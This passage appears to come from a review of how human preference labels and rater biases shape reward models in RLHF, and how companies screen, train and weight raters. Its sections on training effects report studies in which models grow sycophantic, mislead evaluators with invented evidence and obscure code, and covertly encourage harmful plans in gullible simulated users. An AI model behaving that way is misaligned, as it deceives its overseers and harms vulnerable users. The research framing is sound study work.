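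Expertise may still matter for some qualities that seem to be matters of taste. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three experts with crowd workers on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The comparison used 21 questions, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or dismissed the other person's feelings. The experts agreed with each other more than the crowd workers did.

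Experts agreed best on behaviour that is visible in the text. Their kappa, which gave partial credit for near misses, was 0.77 for practical advice but only 0.29 for whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings. Crowd workers' agreement with the experts correlated only weakly (0.17) with the experts' agreement with each other, which suggests that the crowd workers weren't merely finding the same questions difficult. For the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.67.

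Kumar and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so closer agreement among experts shows only that they applied a more consistent standard. The experts' training may have taught them to read a conversation in the same way. Their standard may not match what a distressed person finds comforting, and for preference data the user's own reaction might be the better reference.

Experts' advantage is therefore clearest for facts. They did much better than other raters on planted factual errors but little or no better on planted spelling errors, and there was no sign that they were better at ignoring length. An expert can judge whether an answer's tone and formatting meet a written standard, but has no special authority over which style a user should like.

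### Whether experts are the right reference

Nearly every study defines "expert" differently. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the experts were the researchers running the project. Wu and Aji required a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and Nahum and colleagues used two members of their own team. Only Kumar and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of the subject. Someone with a history degree has no particular advantage in judging a tax question, so results for one kind of expert may not apply to another.

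None of these comparisons is between ordinary raters and doctors, lawyers or programmers judging the same answers in their own field. The gap should be wider there, since a layperson can tell that ten cups of coffee is too many but can't tell whether a plausible drug dose is wrong. Professionals might also be harder to fool with confident prose. But in a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers researching questions of law and medicine became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers when they had more time and access to sources. A professional who already trusts the model might skip the check that would catch the error.

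Experts also react to irrelevant features. In Wu and Aji's experiment, they tended to favour whichever answer came second. The paper is inconsistent about crowd workers, describing them in one place as almost unbiased about order and in another as clearly preferring the first answer. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel a preference for position, but not one for length, because an answer's length is the same in either order.

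Comparing raters with biased expert labels can penalise the more accurate rater. Suppose a company values accuracy most and pairs short correct answers with longer ones that contain one minor error. Judging by their ratings, Wu and Aji's experts would choose the longer answer about 65% of the time. A rater who always chose the correct answer would agree with them on about 35% of these pairs, while one who always chose the longer answer would agree on about 65%. The experts' ratings are too imprecise to rely on the exact figures, but the problem would arise whenever experts choose the worse answer more than half the time. It matters most when a company uses expert labels to test raters and decide which ones to keep.

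Experts can reduce the problem by working separately, checking sources and recording their reasons before they discuss a disagreement. Planting errors avoids the problem, because the person who wrote the error knows where it is. But in a specialist field, only someone with the relevant knowledge can write an error that is definitely wrong but hard to spot.

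## What misled labels do to a trained model

Experts check few preference labels, so most mistakes stay in the training data. Random mistakes weaken what the reward model learns about quality, while mistakes that raters make because they all like some cue teach it to reward that cue.

### Random flips and shared bias

Suppose a share p of raters prefers the better of two answers, and a software fault then reverses a share e of the labels at random. The better answer wins in the data with probability

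p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e.

The first term counts votes for the better answer that the fault did not change, and the second counts votes for the worse answer that it flipped. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the result is 0.68. The preference is weaker but still favors the better answer, and this holds for any e below one half. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the better answer's lead falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A company can make up for this by buying roughly three times as many labels.

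Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that all raters share. If every rater in the earlier model has a discernment of 1 and a susceptibility of 2, training fits a reward equal to the answer's quality plus two points for each unit of the cue. A confident wrong answer that is one point worse than the alternative but has one more unit of the cue then scores one point higher. If the reward model generalises from such pairs, it also gives the extra points to confident answers on subjects where raters made no mistakes.

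*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what training does with such a reward. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The answer's reward is r, and β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers.

In the simplest case, all answers with the cue score d points higher than all answers without it, and training multiplies the odds of the cue by e^(βd). If 10% of the starting model's answers have the cue, d is 0.5 and β is 4, the share rises to 45%. If d is −0.5, the share falls to 1.5%. Random label flips move d toward zero, but a bias that raters share can change its sign.

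Rewards also vary among answers with the same cue, and when β is large, the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show that a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can then outweigh a higher average reward for answers that correct the user. Training with the same reward model could therefore reduce sycophancy when β is small and increase it when β is large. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, training has little sycophancy to amplify. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and the model's behaviour drifted as a result in every configuration they tried.

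The mathematics applies to any cue that raters reward, no matter why they like it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same reasoning to labels that shift with a rater's state, but only sketches the argument for that case.

### Training on artificial noise

To measure how much random errors matter, researchers corrupt labels on purpose and train on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this with T5-Large, a small language model with 770 million parameters. It learned to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in conversations from Anthropic's dataset, through direct preference optimisation. A larger model trained on the original human preferences defined which answer was better. The researchers then added errors of one of three kinds:

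- They reversed every label with the same probability.
- They made errors more likely when two answers had similar scores.
- They added random amounts to the scores before comparing them.

The outcome was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, when the labels carried no information. The flip formula helps explain why the win rate fell faster at high noise levels. Going from 10% to 20% noise removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it.

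Gao and colleagues put the noise in real preference data at 20% to 40%, which reaches the edge of the steep part. They also found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise at the same rate, and concluded that only the rate matters. That conclusion can't extend to misleading cues, because all three kinds of noise leave the better answer more likely to win every pair, and none favours long or confident answers.

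The type of noise did matter when the data was cleaned by dropping pairs with close scores. The second and third kinds of error cluster in those pairs, so dropping them improved the results with a suitable threshold, even though it discarded more than half the pairs. It did not help with uniform flips. The filter also relied on the model that had defined the right answers, which a company would not have.

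As a companion to the choice-blindness study, Wu ran a similar experiment on reward models. He randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset, then trained two models: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. The main measure was the reward margin, which is how much higher the model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one, on average, on test pairs with unswapped labels. DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of the training labels were swapped, and Gemma's halved at 32.6%.

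For a pair on which 80% of raters agree, the flip formula predicts a halving when 22% of labels are swapped, and no pair should need more than 25%. The larger model withstood more swaps than that, so its scores don't follow the formula exactly. Wu suggests that capacity helps and that the much larger reward models used in industry may tolerate more, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The data also contained mistakes before any labels were swapped. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, swapping 20% of all labels at random would bring the total to 32%.

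In a further test, Wu reversed the labels on 30% of the pairs, chosen by margin. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, whereas reversing the clearest pairs left it largely intact. This seems to conflict with Gao's finding that errors on close pairs do no special harm. But Gao's labels on close pairs were at worst random, while Wu reversed every pair he chose, which made the errors systematic. That doesn't explain why reversing the clearest pairs did so little damage, since one would expect those labels to contradict the rest of the data most strongly.

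### How accuracy misses the damage

Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it scores the chosen answer higher. In Wu's experiment, this measure hardly changed until the corruption was extreme. The table gives the results for DeBERTa, whose accuracy started at about two thirds.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Test pairs on which the model changed its choice | Correlation of score with length |
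|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | – | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 0.15 |

Accuracy depends only on which answer the reward model scores higher. If the better answer's lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, the ranking still counts as correct, but training with the reward model depends on the size of that lead.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the accuracy figure. With 10% of labels swapped, the model changed its choice on 11.3% of test pairs but lost only 0.9 points of accuracy, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen even without swapped labels, since two reward models trained on clean data with different random seeds also disagree on some pairs.

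Random errors and bias are not fully separate, because random swaps made the scores depend more on length (last column). Swaps weaken the evidence for length and for quality equally, but a model may need fewer clean examples to learn something as simple as length. At 50% swaps, the labels contain no evidence about either, yet the rank order of the scores followed length more closely than at any other level (a correlation of 0.39), a pattern that can't have come from the raters. The table's figure for that level is low because the scores had shrunk almost to nothing.

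To test whether weaker reward models lead to worse answers, Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the uncorrupted one then scored that answer. The average gain over a random answer was 0.335 points with clean labels and about zero when half the labels were swapped. The corrupted models' own scores for the selected answers still rose with the number of answers available, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of eight whatever the numbers mean. Comparing several trained models with a clean reference does reveal even 10% corruption, but this requires clean labels, which a company would presumably use for training if it had them.

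A shared bias is harder still to detect, because the test labels usually come from the same kind of rater as the training labels. In the earlier dataset, one pair in five has a strong cue, and raters are right 30% of the time on those pairs and 80% on the rest. A perfect reward model would match 70% of the test labels. A model that chose the worse answer on every pair with a strong cue and the better answer on all the others would match 78%, although it would be right on only 80% of pairs. A developer who selected the model that matched more test labels would therefore select the biased one. Wu's experiment would also miss a shared bias, since his clean reward model was trained on Anthropic's original labels and would share whatever biases those contain.

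### From preference data to reward models

The experiments with flipped labels show how much error a model can tolerate in training, but those errors were artificial. Another approach is to look in existing preference data for features that raters favour too often, then test whether reward models trained on that data favour them too.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in 2,500 answer pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference datasets that many open reward models use. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

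Structured answers may be preferred because they are better. To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Four reward models trained on Skywork scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%. Across all five features, the version they scored higher differed from the majority human choice on 39.4% of pairs. On average, a feature's presence had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

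The problem seems to arise at different points for different features. People liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did, so the models' preference appears to reflect a real human one, whether or not it was a good one. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. The people who judged the isolated pairs did not share the models' preference for either feature, so susceptible raters are unlikely to fully explain it.

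Even a perfectly trained reward model would exaggerate the raters' bias somewhat. A win rate of 54.4% for jargon corresponds to a lead of 0.18 points. Raters with this bias would still choose the plainer answer 46% of the time, and the bias may be too weak to notice in any one of them. But a reward model that adds 0.18 points for jargon scores the jargon version higher every time the answers are otherwise equal.

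Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the features. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, mainly because the models improved on jargon and vagueness, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. For structure and sycophancy, conflicts rose by about four to five points. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the training overcorrected. Existing labels can be repaired to some extent without replacing raters, but only if someone has identified the feature and checked what people think of it.

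### From reward models to the people who judge the answers

Hosking and colleagues, whose workers overlooked errors in assertive answers, also looked for signs that training makes models more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on a large amount of human preference data, with Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. People found Llama 2's answers more assertive than Command's answers with the same quality rating. The models also differed in size, training data and developer, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. If assertiveness inflates quality ratings, as their other results suggest, Llama 2's answers may also have been worse than Command's at the same rating.

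In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared the same model before and after training, in a controlled study, to measure whether people became worse at judging its answers. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known right answers.

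The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with three different rewards. Two were reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. The third, for programming, imitated raters because there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly tried two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise.

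They then hired 35 people for the questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students with programming experience. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had written an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgements. False approvals in the table are wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counted only on questions that both versions got wrong.

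| Reward used in training | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False approvals, before → after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points and barely changed the share that were correct. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort doesn't explain the higher approval. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed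 every test an evaluator wrote.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Raters who can check the whole source might do better. The models are also small and old by current standards, and the percentages may not carry over to newer ones.

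When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its answers improved, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The imperfect rewards therefore caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the imperfection came from raters' mistakes. A reward model trained on flawless labels would still score some answers wrongly, and the programming reward used no human labels.

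### The share due to the most susceptible raters

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the most easily misled raters. Wen and colleagues come closest with real people, since they report how many evaluators got worse at judging. The shares were 71% to 90%. If the trained model had fooled only a susceptible few, roughly half of the others would have got worse by chance, so these shares suggest a broader effect. However, these evaluators were judging the finished model. Other people had supplied the labels for the question task, and nobody measured how susceptible those people were.

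A company also can't tell from the trained model which kind of pool produced its labels. The mixed and uniform pools described earlier both split evenly on the same pair, so both produce a lead of zero. To tell the two apart, the company would have to retrain without the labels of its most susceptible raters and compare that model with one trained after removing the same number of raters at random.

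A small susceptible minority should have little influence in ordinary preference data. Suppose 98% of raters each have a 73% chance of choosing the better answer, and the other 2% always fall for a misleading cue and choose the worse one. The better answer's lead, in log-odds, drops only from 1.00 to 0.93. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a minority of that size did much more damage. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. In one setting, users discussed personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Some approved of harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

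Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while it behaved properly with everyone else. The manipulative models from these experiments often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. The users were simulated, and the researchers had written the difference between them into the prompts, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how common such users are.

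The model could target these users because they were rating their own conversations with it. When a hired rater judges a stranger's conversation, nothing in the text identifies the rater, so the rater's mistakes only shift the average. But if visitors to Chatbot Arena who are easily flattered also tend to write in a recognisable way, a reward model trained on their votes could learn to reward flattery for prompts like theirs. A small group would then have a large effect on the answers its own members receive.

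## Screening raters with tests, traps and consistency checks

A company can try to keep easily misled raters out of its pool by testing applicants or by hiding checks among the paid comparisons. Every check compares a rater's answer with some standard, and that standard determines which mistakes the company can catch.

| Check | Standard of comparison | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it misses |
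|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance test | Answers by researchers or experts | Misread instructions, missing knowledge | Biases that the researchers share |
| Attention check | An instruction hidden in the task | Not reading | Being misled while reading carefully |
| Hidden item with an obvious answer | The known answer | Carelessness | Susceptibility, because the item has no misleading cue |
| Repeated item | The rater's own earlier answer | Random choices | Any mistake the rater makes consistently |
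| Agreement with other raters | Other raters' answers | Unusual labelling | Shared bias |
| Trap item | The known answer, with a cue on the worse one | Susceptibility | Susceptibility to cues that the test leaves out |

Only trap items directly test how easily a rater is misled. A rater who reads both leap-year answers in full and still chooses the confident but wrong one would pass an attention check, and would probably pass a consistency check by making the same choice again.

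Attention checks, such as an instruction to click the left answer whatever it contains, are less reliable than they look. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who passed such checks still gave inconsistent ratings. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which genuine participants failed checks for innocent reasons.

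### Entrance tests

The best-documented entrance tests are those used for older models. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect preference data, OpenAI chose people mainly for agreeing with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. The survey found no further information for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work.

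Meta described a longer procedure in *Llama 2* (2023). Applicants took four tests, one of which asked them to grade or rank answers in 31 questions. To pass it, they had to match the preferences of Meta's team on at least 27 questions (87%). OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time when they compared summaries. If Meta's questions had been that ambiguous, with two options each, only about 5% of people as good as the researchers would have passed. Meta presumably chose clearer questions, but those reveal little about how someone handles a convincing wrong answer. An applicant who liked long answers as much as the team did would also have had an advantage.

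More recent projects still test for agreement with experts. *D2VBench* (2026), which tests language models on everyday dilemmas about values, required annotators to have a master's degree, score at least 85 out of 100 on a theory test and reach a kappa of 0.75 with expert labels on 50 samples. Applicants might fail the agreement requirement because their values differ from the experts'. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, set a pass mark of 0.7 for matching reference answers. When an applicant's score differed from the reference, a supervisor read the applicant's comments to judge how serious the difference was, so applicants could defend unusual answers.

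### A trap test worked through

Suppose one rater in five picks the worse answer on 70% of misleading items, and everyone else does so on 20%. The pool then gets 30% of these items wrong. A company gives each rater ten trap items and rejects anyone who fails too many. The table shows the results for different limits on the number of failures allowed.

| Rejected after | Susceptible raters rejected | Other raters rejected | Error rate of the raters who remain |
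|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more failures | 99% | 12% | 20% |
| 5 or more failures | 95% | 3% | 21% |
| 6 or more failures | 85% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 7 or more failures | 65% | 0.1% | 24% |

Five failures is a sensible limit here. With that limit, the company removes about a fifth of its raters, nearly all of them susceptible, and the error rate on misleading items falls from 30% to 21%.

Screening cannot reduce the remaining 20% error rate, because everyone left in the pool has that rate. Taking the majority of three labels would cut it to about 10%, but only if the raters' mistakes are independent.

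The two separate groups make screening look unusually effective because they give the true error rates a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with about 11 in the earlier example with 20 trap items. If error rates vary smoothly around 30% with a standard deviation of 11 points, rejecting people after five failures still removes a fifth of the raters, but the error rate falls only to about 27%. Many of those rejected are only slightly worse than average or had bad luck.

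In each test item, the worse answer must be definitely but not obviously worse, and the cues should resemble those in the model's real answers. Some items need the cue on the better answer, so that the test doesn't favour raters who distrust the cue. Raters who recognise a test may read more carefully than usual, so traps have to look like ordinary work. The company also has to repeat the test from time to time, because nobody has directly measured how long differences in susceptibility last.

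### Repeated items, and paying for consistency

Many comparisons have no known answer, so they can't be used as trap items. The company can instead repeat a comparison and check whether each rater makes the same choice again. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with having an expert check the labels.

They assume that a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The rater then makes the same choice on a repeated comparison with probability

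(1 + η(1 − δ)) / 2,

where δ measures how much even a careful rater wavers. The probability of agreeing with an expert is (1 + ηc) / 2. Here c is close to 1 if careful people nearly always choose the same answer, and close to 0 if the comparisons are close calls.

On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert check would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to reliably judge how careful the rater is. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company would have to inspect a large part of the work, and they point out that it could then hire the experts to label the data instead. On the fourth dataset, most pairs had a clear winner, so a much smaller sample was enough.

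In practice, a company that only counts agreements may need far more. Suppose it wants to distinguish raters who are always careful from raters who are careful 80% of the time, with a 10% risk of error either way. If careful raters agree with the expert 62.5% of the time, about the rate at which workers agreed with researchers at Anthropic, c is 0.25 and the company needs about 2,500 expert labels per rater. If careful raters repeat their own choices 90% of the time, about 120 repeated items are enough. But 90% may be optimistic. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days, and at that rate the company would need about 1,100 repeated items.

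The assumption about coin flips is a bigger problem. A rater who is always misled by length makes the same wrong choice twice and appears careful. In the statistical model from earlier, highly susceptible raters agree with each other more often than resistant ones on a pair with a misleading cue. The same arithmetic applies when one rater judges the pair twice without remembering the first choice, so a company that kept the raters who were most consistent on such pairs would keep the most easily misled ones.

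Liu and colleagues also compared two ways to pay raters based on these checks. A company can pay a bonus to raters who pass a threshold, or raise pay steadily with the share of checks passed. In their model, the rater decides how much care to take, and the company loses some value because it sees only a sample of the work. With n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under steadily rising pay. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the loss to a quarter under rising pay, but only to about half under the bonus. The bonus does worse because it mainly motivates raters near the threshold. No other form of contract shrinks the loss faster than steadily rising pay.

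This is a mathematical result about effort, and misled raters may already be trying hard. Paying for consistency would also reward raters who always pick the longer answer, which takes almost no effort and gives perfect consistency on repeated items. Paying for correct answers to trap items would remove that incentive. But money may not make raters much harder to mislead, since the freelancers whom Recchia and colleagues paid $15 for each correct answer still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

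### A filter that changed harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues studied what happens to real ratings when a company keeps only consistent raters. They used two datasets with scores of up to 100. In PRISM, people rated language models' answers in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were.

The researchers first looked for pairs of items that were similar in meaning and rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and answer were identical both times. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference, and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot.

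For the filter, they used a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the themes on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings.

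A person who gives similar scores to all prompts on a theme has a low ratio. The researchers split the annotators at the median and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifted mean ratings by this amount and reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Both figures probably overstate the filter's effect. The 13.2 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves. If the halves are equally large, the overall average lies midway between them, so dropping the inconsistent half moves it by about 6.6 points.

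The researchers simulated majority verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and using a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. If the simulation included all 150 PluriHarms prompts, 17 changes are 11%, and only the two counts combined, 28 prompts, come close to 18.6%. Drawing from a random half of the annotators would also change some close verdicts, so consistency itself may account for fewer than 17 changes.

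The flips show only that the choice of annotators matters, not that the new verdicts are better, because nobody knows the true harm score of these prompts. The filter may not have kept the better judges. Suppose five prompts about weapons range from a question about museum pieces to a request for bomb-making instructions. One rater scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 100, and another gives all five a 90. The second rater's scores vary less within the theme, so if both raters vary equally across other subjects, the second has a lower inconsistency ratio. But only the first rater distinguished the harmless prompt from the dangerous one. Some of the stricter ratings in the consistent half may therefore come from people who react to the topic and pay less attention to the request.

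A few of the PluriHarms pairs allow a fairer test because one prompt is clearly more harmful than the other. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version, which is hard to defend on any view of harm. In 7.9% of the 392 observations on four such pairs, the rater scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. A company could screen raters with such pairs without knowing the exact score any prompt deserves.

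Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by their measures would improve a reward model. In their data, demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, so a company could not use an applicant's profile in place of a test. The ratios varied smoothly, with no separate group of bad annotators, and their standard deviation was about 0.09 between people and 0.19 between themes. If susceptibility varies in the same way, screening would help less than in the illustration with two groups.

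As a cheap consistency check, the researchers recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. But 20 repeats give only a rough score, because someone who makes the same choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from 60% to 95%.

### Raters who disagree without being wrong

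When several people label the same items, a company can check their agreement at no extra cost, but if it removes those who disagree with the rest, it may be removing them for their opinions. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on two datasets whose creators had already used several kinds of evidence to identify low-quality participants, or spammers. In the first, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged 350 items for harmful language. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their work.

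The researchers ranked participants with three methods and removed those at the bottom. The first method was each person's average agreement with everyone else, measured by kappa. The second, CrowdTruth, also uses agreement but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true answer and how they respond when they are not trying.

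A company that removed nobody would classify 85% of the people in the first dataset correctly and 81% in the second, because most participants were genuine. In the survey, no method was more accurate than this. In the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE were more accurate only when they removed fewer than 10% of participants, and they worked best at 2 to 4%. Once the methods removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine participants.

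These methods work best against people who answer at random, but most of the real spammers gave answers with much the same statistical pattern as everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with other people more often than a thoughtful person with a minority view does. In preference data, a rater who always picks the longer answer would likewise score well on agreement wherever most raters prefer longer answers.

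Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding test questions with known answers and recording data such as how long people spend on each item. Their evidence is limited to two datasets, because few projects keep the labels of people they remove. Both datasets also contain judgements on which people legitimately differ, so the methods may work better on factual questions. Still, the median split in Ghafouri's analysis removed ten times the share of people that Fleisig and colleagues found safe to remove, although it used a different measure.

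In *Diverging Preferences*, faults such as factual errors played a part in only a minority of the disagreements examined, so removing raters for disagreeing would often penalise them for something other than missing an error. The paper links more than 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts, and describes most disagreements as matters of individual taste. That may be too generous to the raters. Someone who picks the longer answer may enjoy the detail or may have mistaken length for accuracy, and only an item with a known answer can show which.

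Removing dissenters also makes it harder for a reward model to learn where people are divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. Standard reward models favoured one answer in these pairs about as decisively as in pairs on which people agreed, even when trained on every individual label. Models trained to predict a range of scores for each answer were better at recognising divided pairs, by 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

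Two projects that removed raters for poor agreement gained little from it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not help, perhaps because OpenAI had already dismissed its weakest labellers. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car features mentioned in adverts, had a rule that flagged annotators only if they agreed poorly with both their peers and a language model. Few annotators had labelled the same adverts, so the rule flagged none of the 44. The researchers then removed two who agreed poorly with the model, and a manual review confirmed that both had misread the task. These two had labelled only 30 of the 5,440 records, and removing them did not change agreement between the human annotators.

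### Training raters instead of selecting them

Unlike selection, training can in principle reduce a bias that all raters share. In the illustration with ten trap items, a course that removed a third of everyone's mistakes would lower the error rate from 30% to 20%. That is about as much as the trap test achieves, and the company would keep all its raters. Doing both would lower the rate to about 14%.

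It is uncertain whether a course could do this for misleading cues. The most relevant experiments, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026), tested ways to change how people choose between two routes in a simple computer game. A delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People can compare two partial routes by the points collected so far or by how close the vehicle's moves came to the best possible ones. These standards can conflict, for instance when a vehicle picks up a coin but drives away from the goal.

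The researchers randomly assigned people to learn one of these standards or to receive only the general instructions, with ten people in each group. Everyone then judged 50 pairs of routes. Both kinds of training moved people's choices significantly towards the standard they had learned (p < 0.01). Labels from people taught to judge decisions helped an algorithm learn to play well, but it learned comparatively poorly from the labels of people taught to count points. A company can therefore succeed in teaching raters a standard and still get worse training data.

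In a second experiment, people trained on the delivery game and then judged routes in a new game with a spaceship. Only the training in counting points carried over. The researchers suspect that judging decisions was too tiring in an unfamiliar game, and people trained in this method did report more trouble concentrating. Untrained people also judged decisions fairly well, which left less room for improvement. Changing the wording of the question was simpler than training people, but had significant effects only for some combinations of standard and game.

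Routes in a game have no confident tone or padding, and all participants had learned the scoring rules, so the experiments are about which standard people apply. A rater who knows that accuracy comes first can still mistake a confident answer for an accurate one.

Trap items could teach raters to resist misleading answers if raters saw the right answer after each one. Such feedback made people much harder to mislead in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but those people may have learned only to distrust one particular assistant. A company would need a second set of items with different cues, including some in which the confident answer is right, to find out whether its raters had learned to check answers.

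## Weighting raters by estimated reliability or confidence

A company that knows some of its raters are weaker can keep them all and count some labels more than others, which preserves whatever information the weaker raters provide. It is hard to work out how much weight each label should get.

### The best weights for independent raters

If raters make their mistakes independently and the company knows how accurate each one is, the problem has an exact solution. A rater who is right with probability p gets the weight

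log(p / (1 − p)).

The company adds up the weights on each side and takes the answer with the larger total. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If both answers are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, a vote from a rater who is right 90% of the time makes the chosen answer nine times as likely as the other to be the better one. For independent votes, these odds multiply, and the logarithm turns the multiplication into addition. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the answer they rejected.

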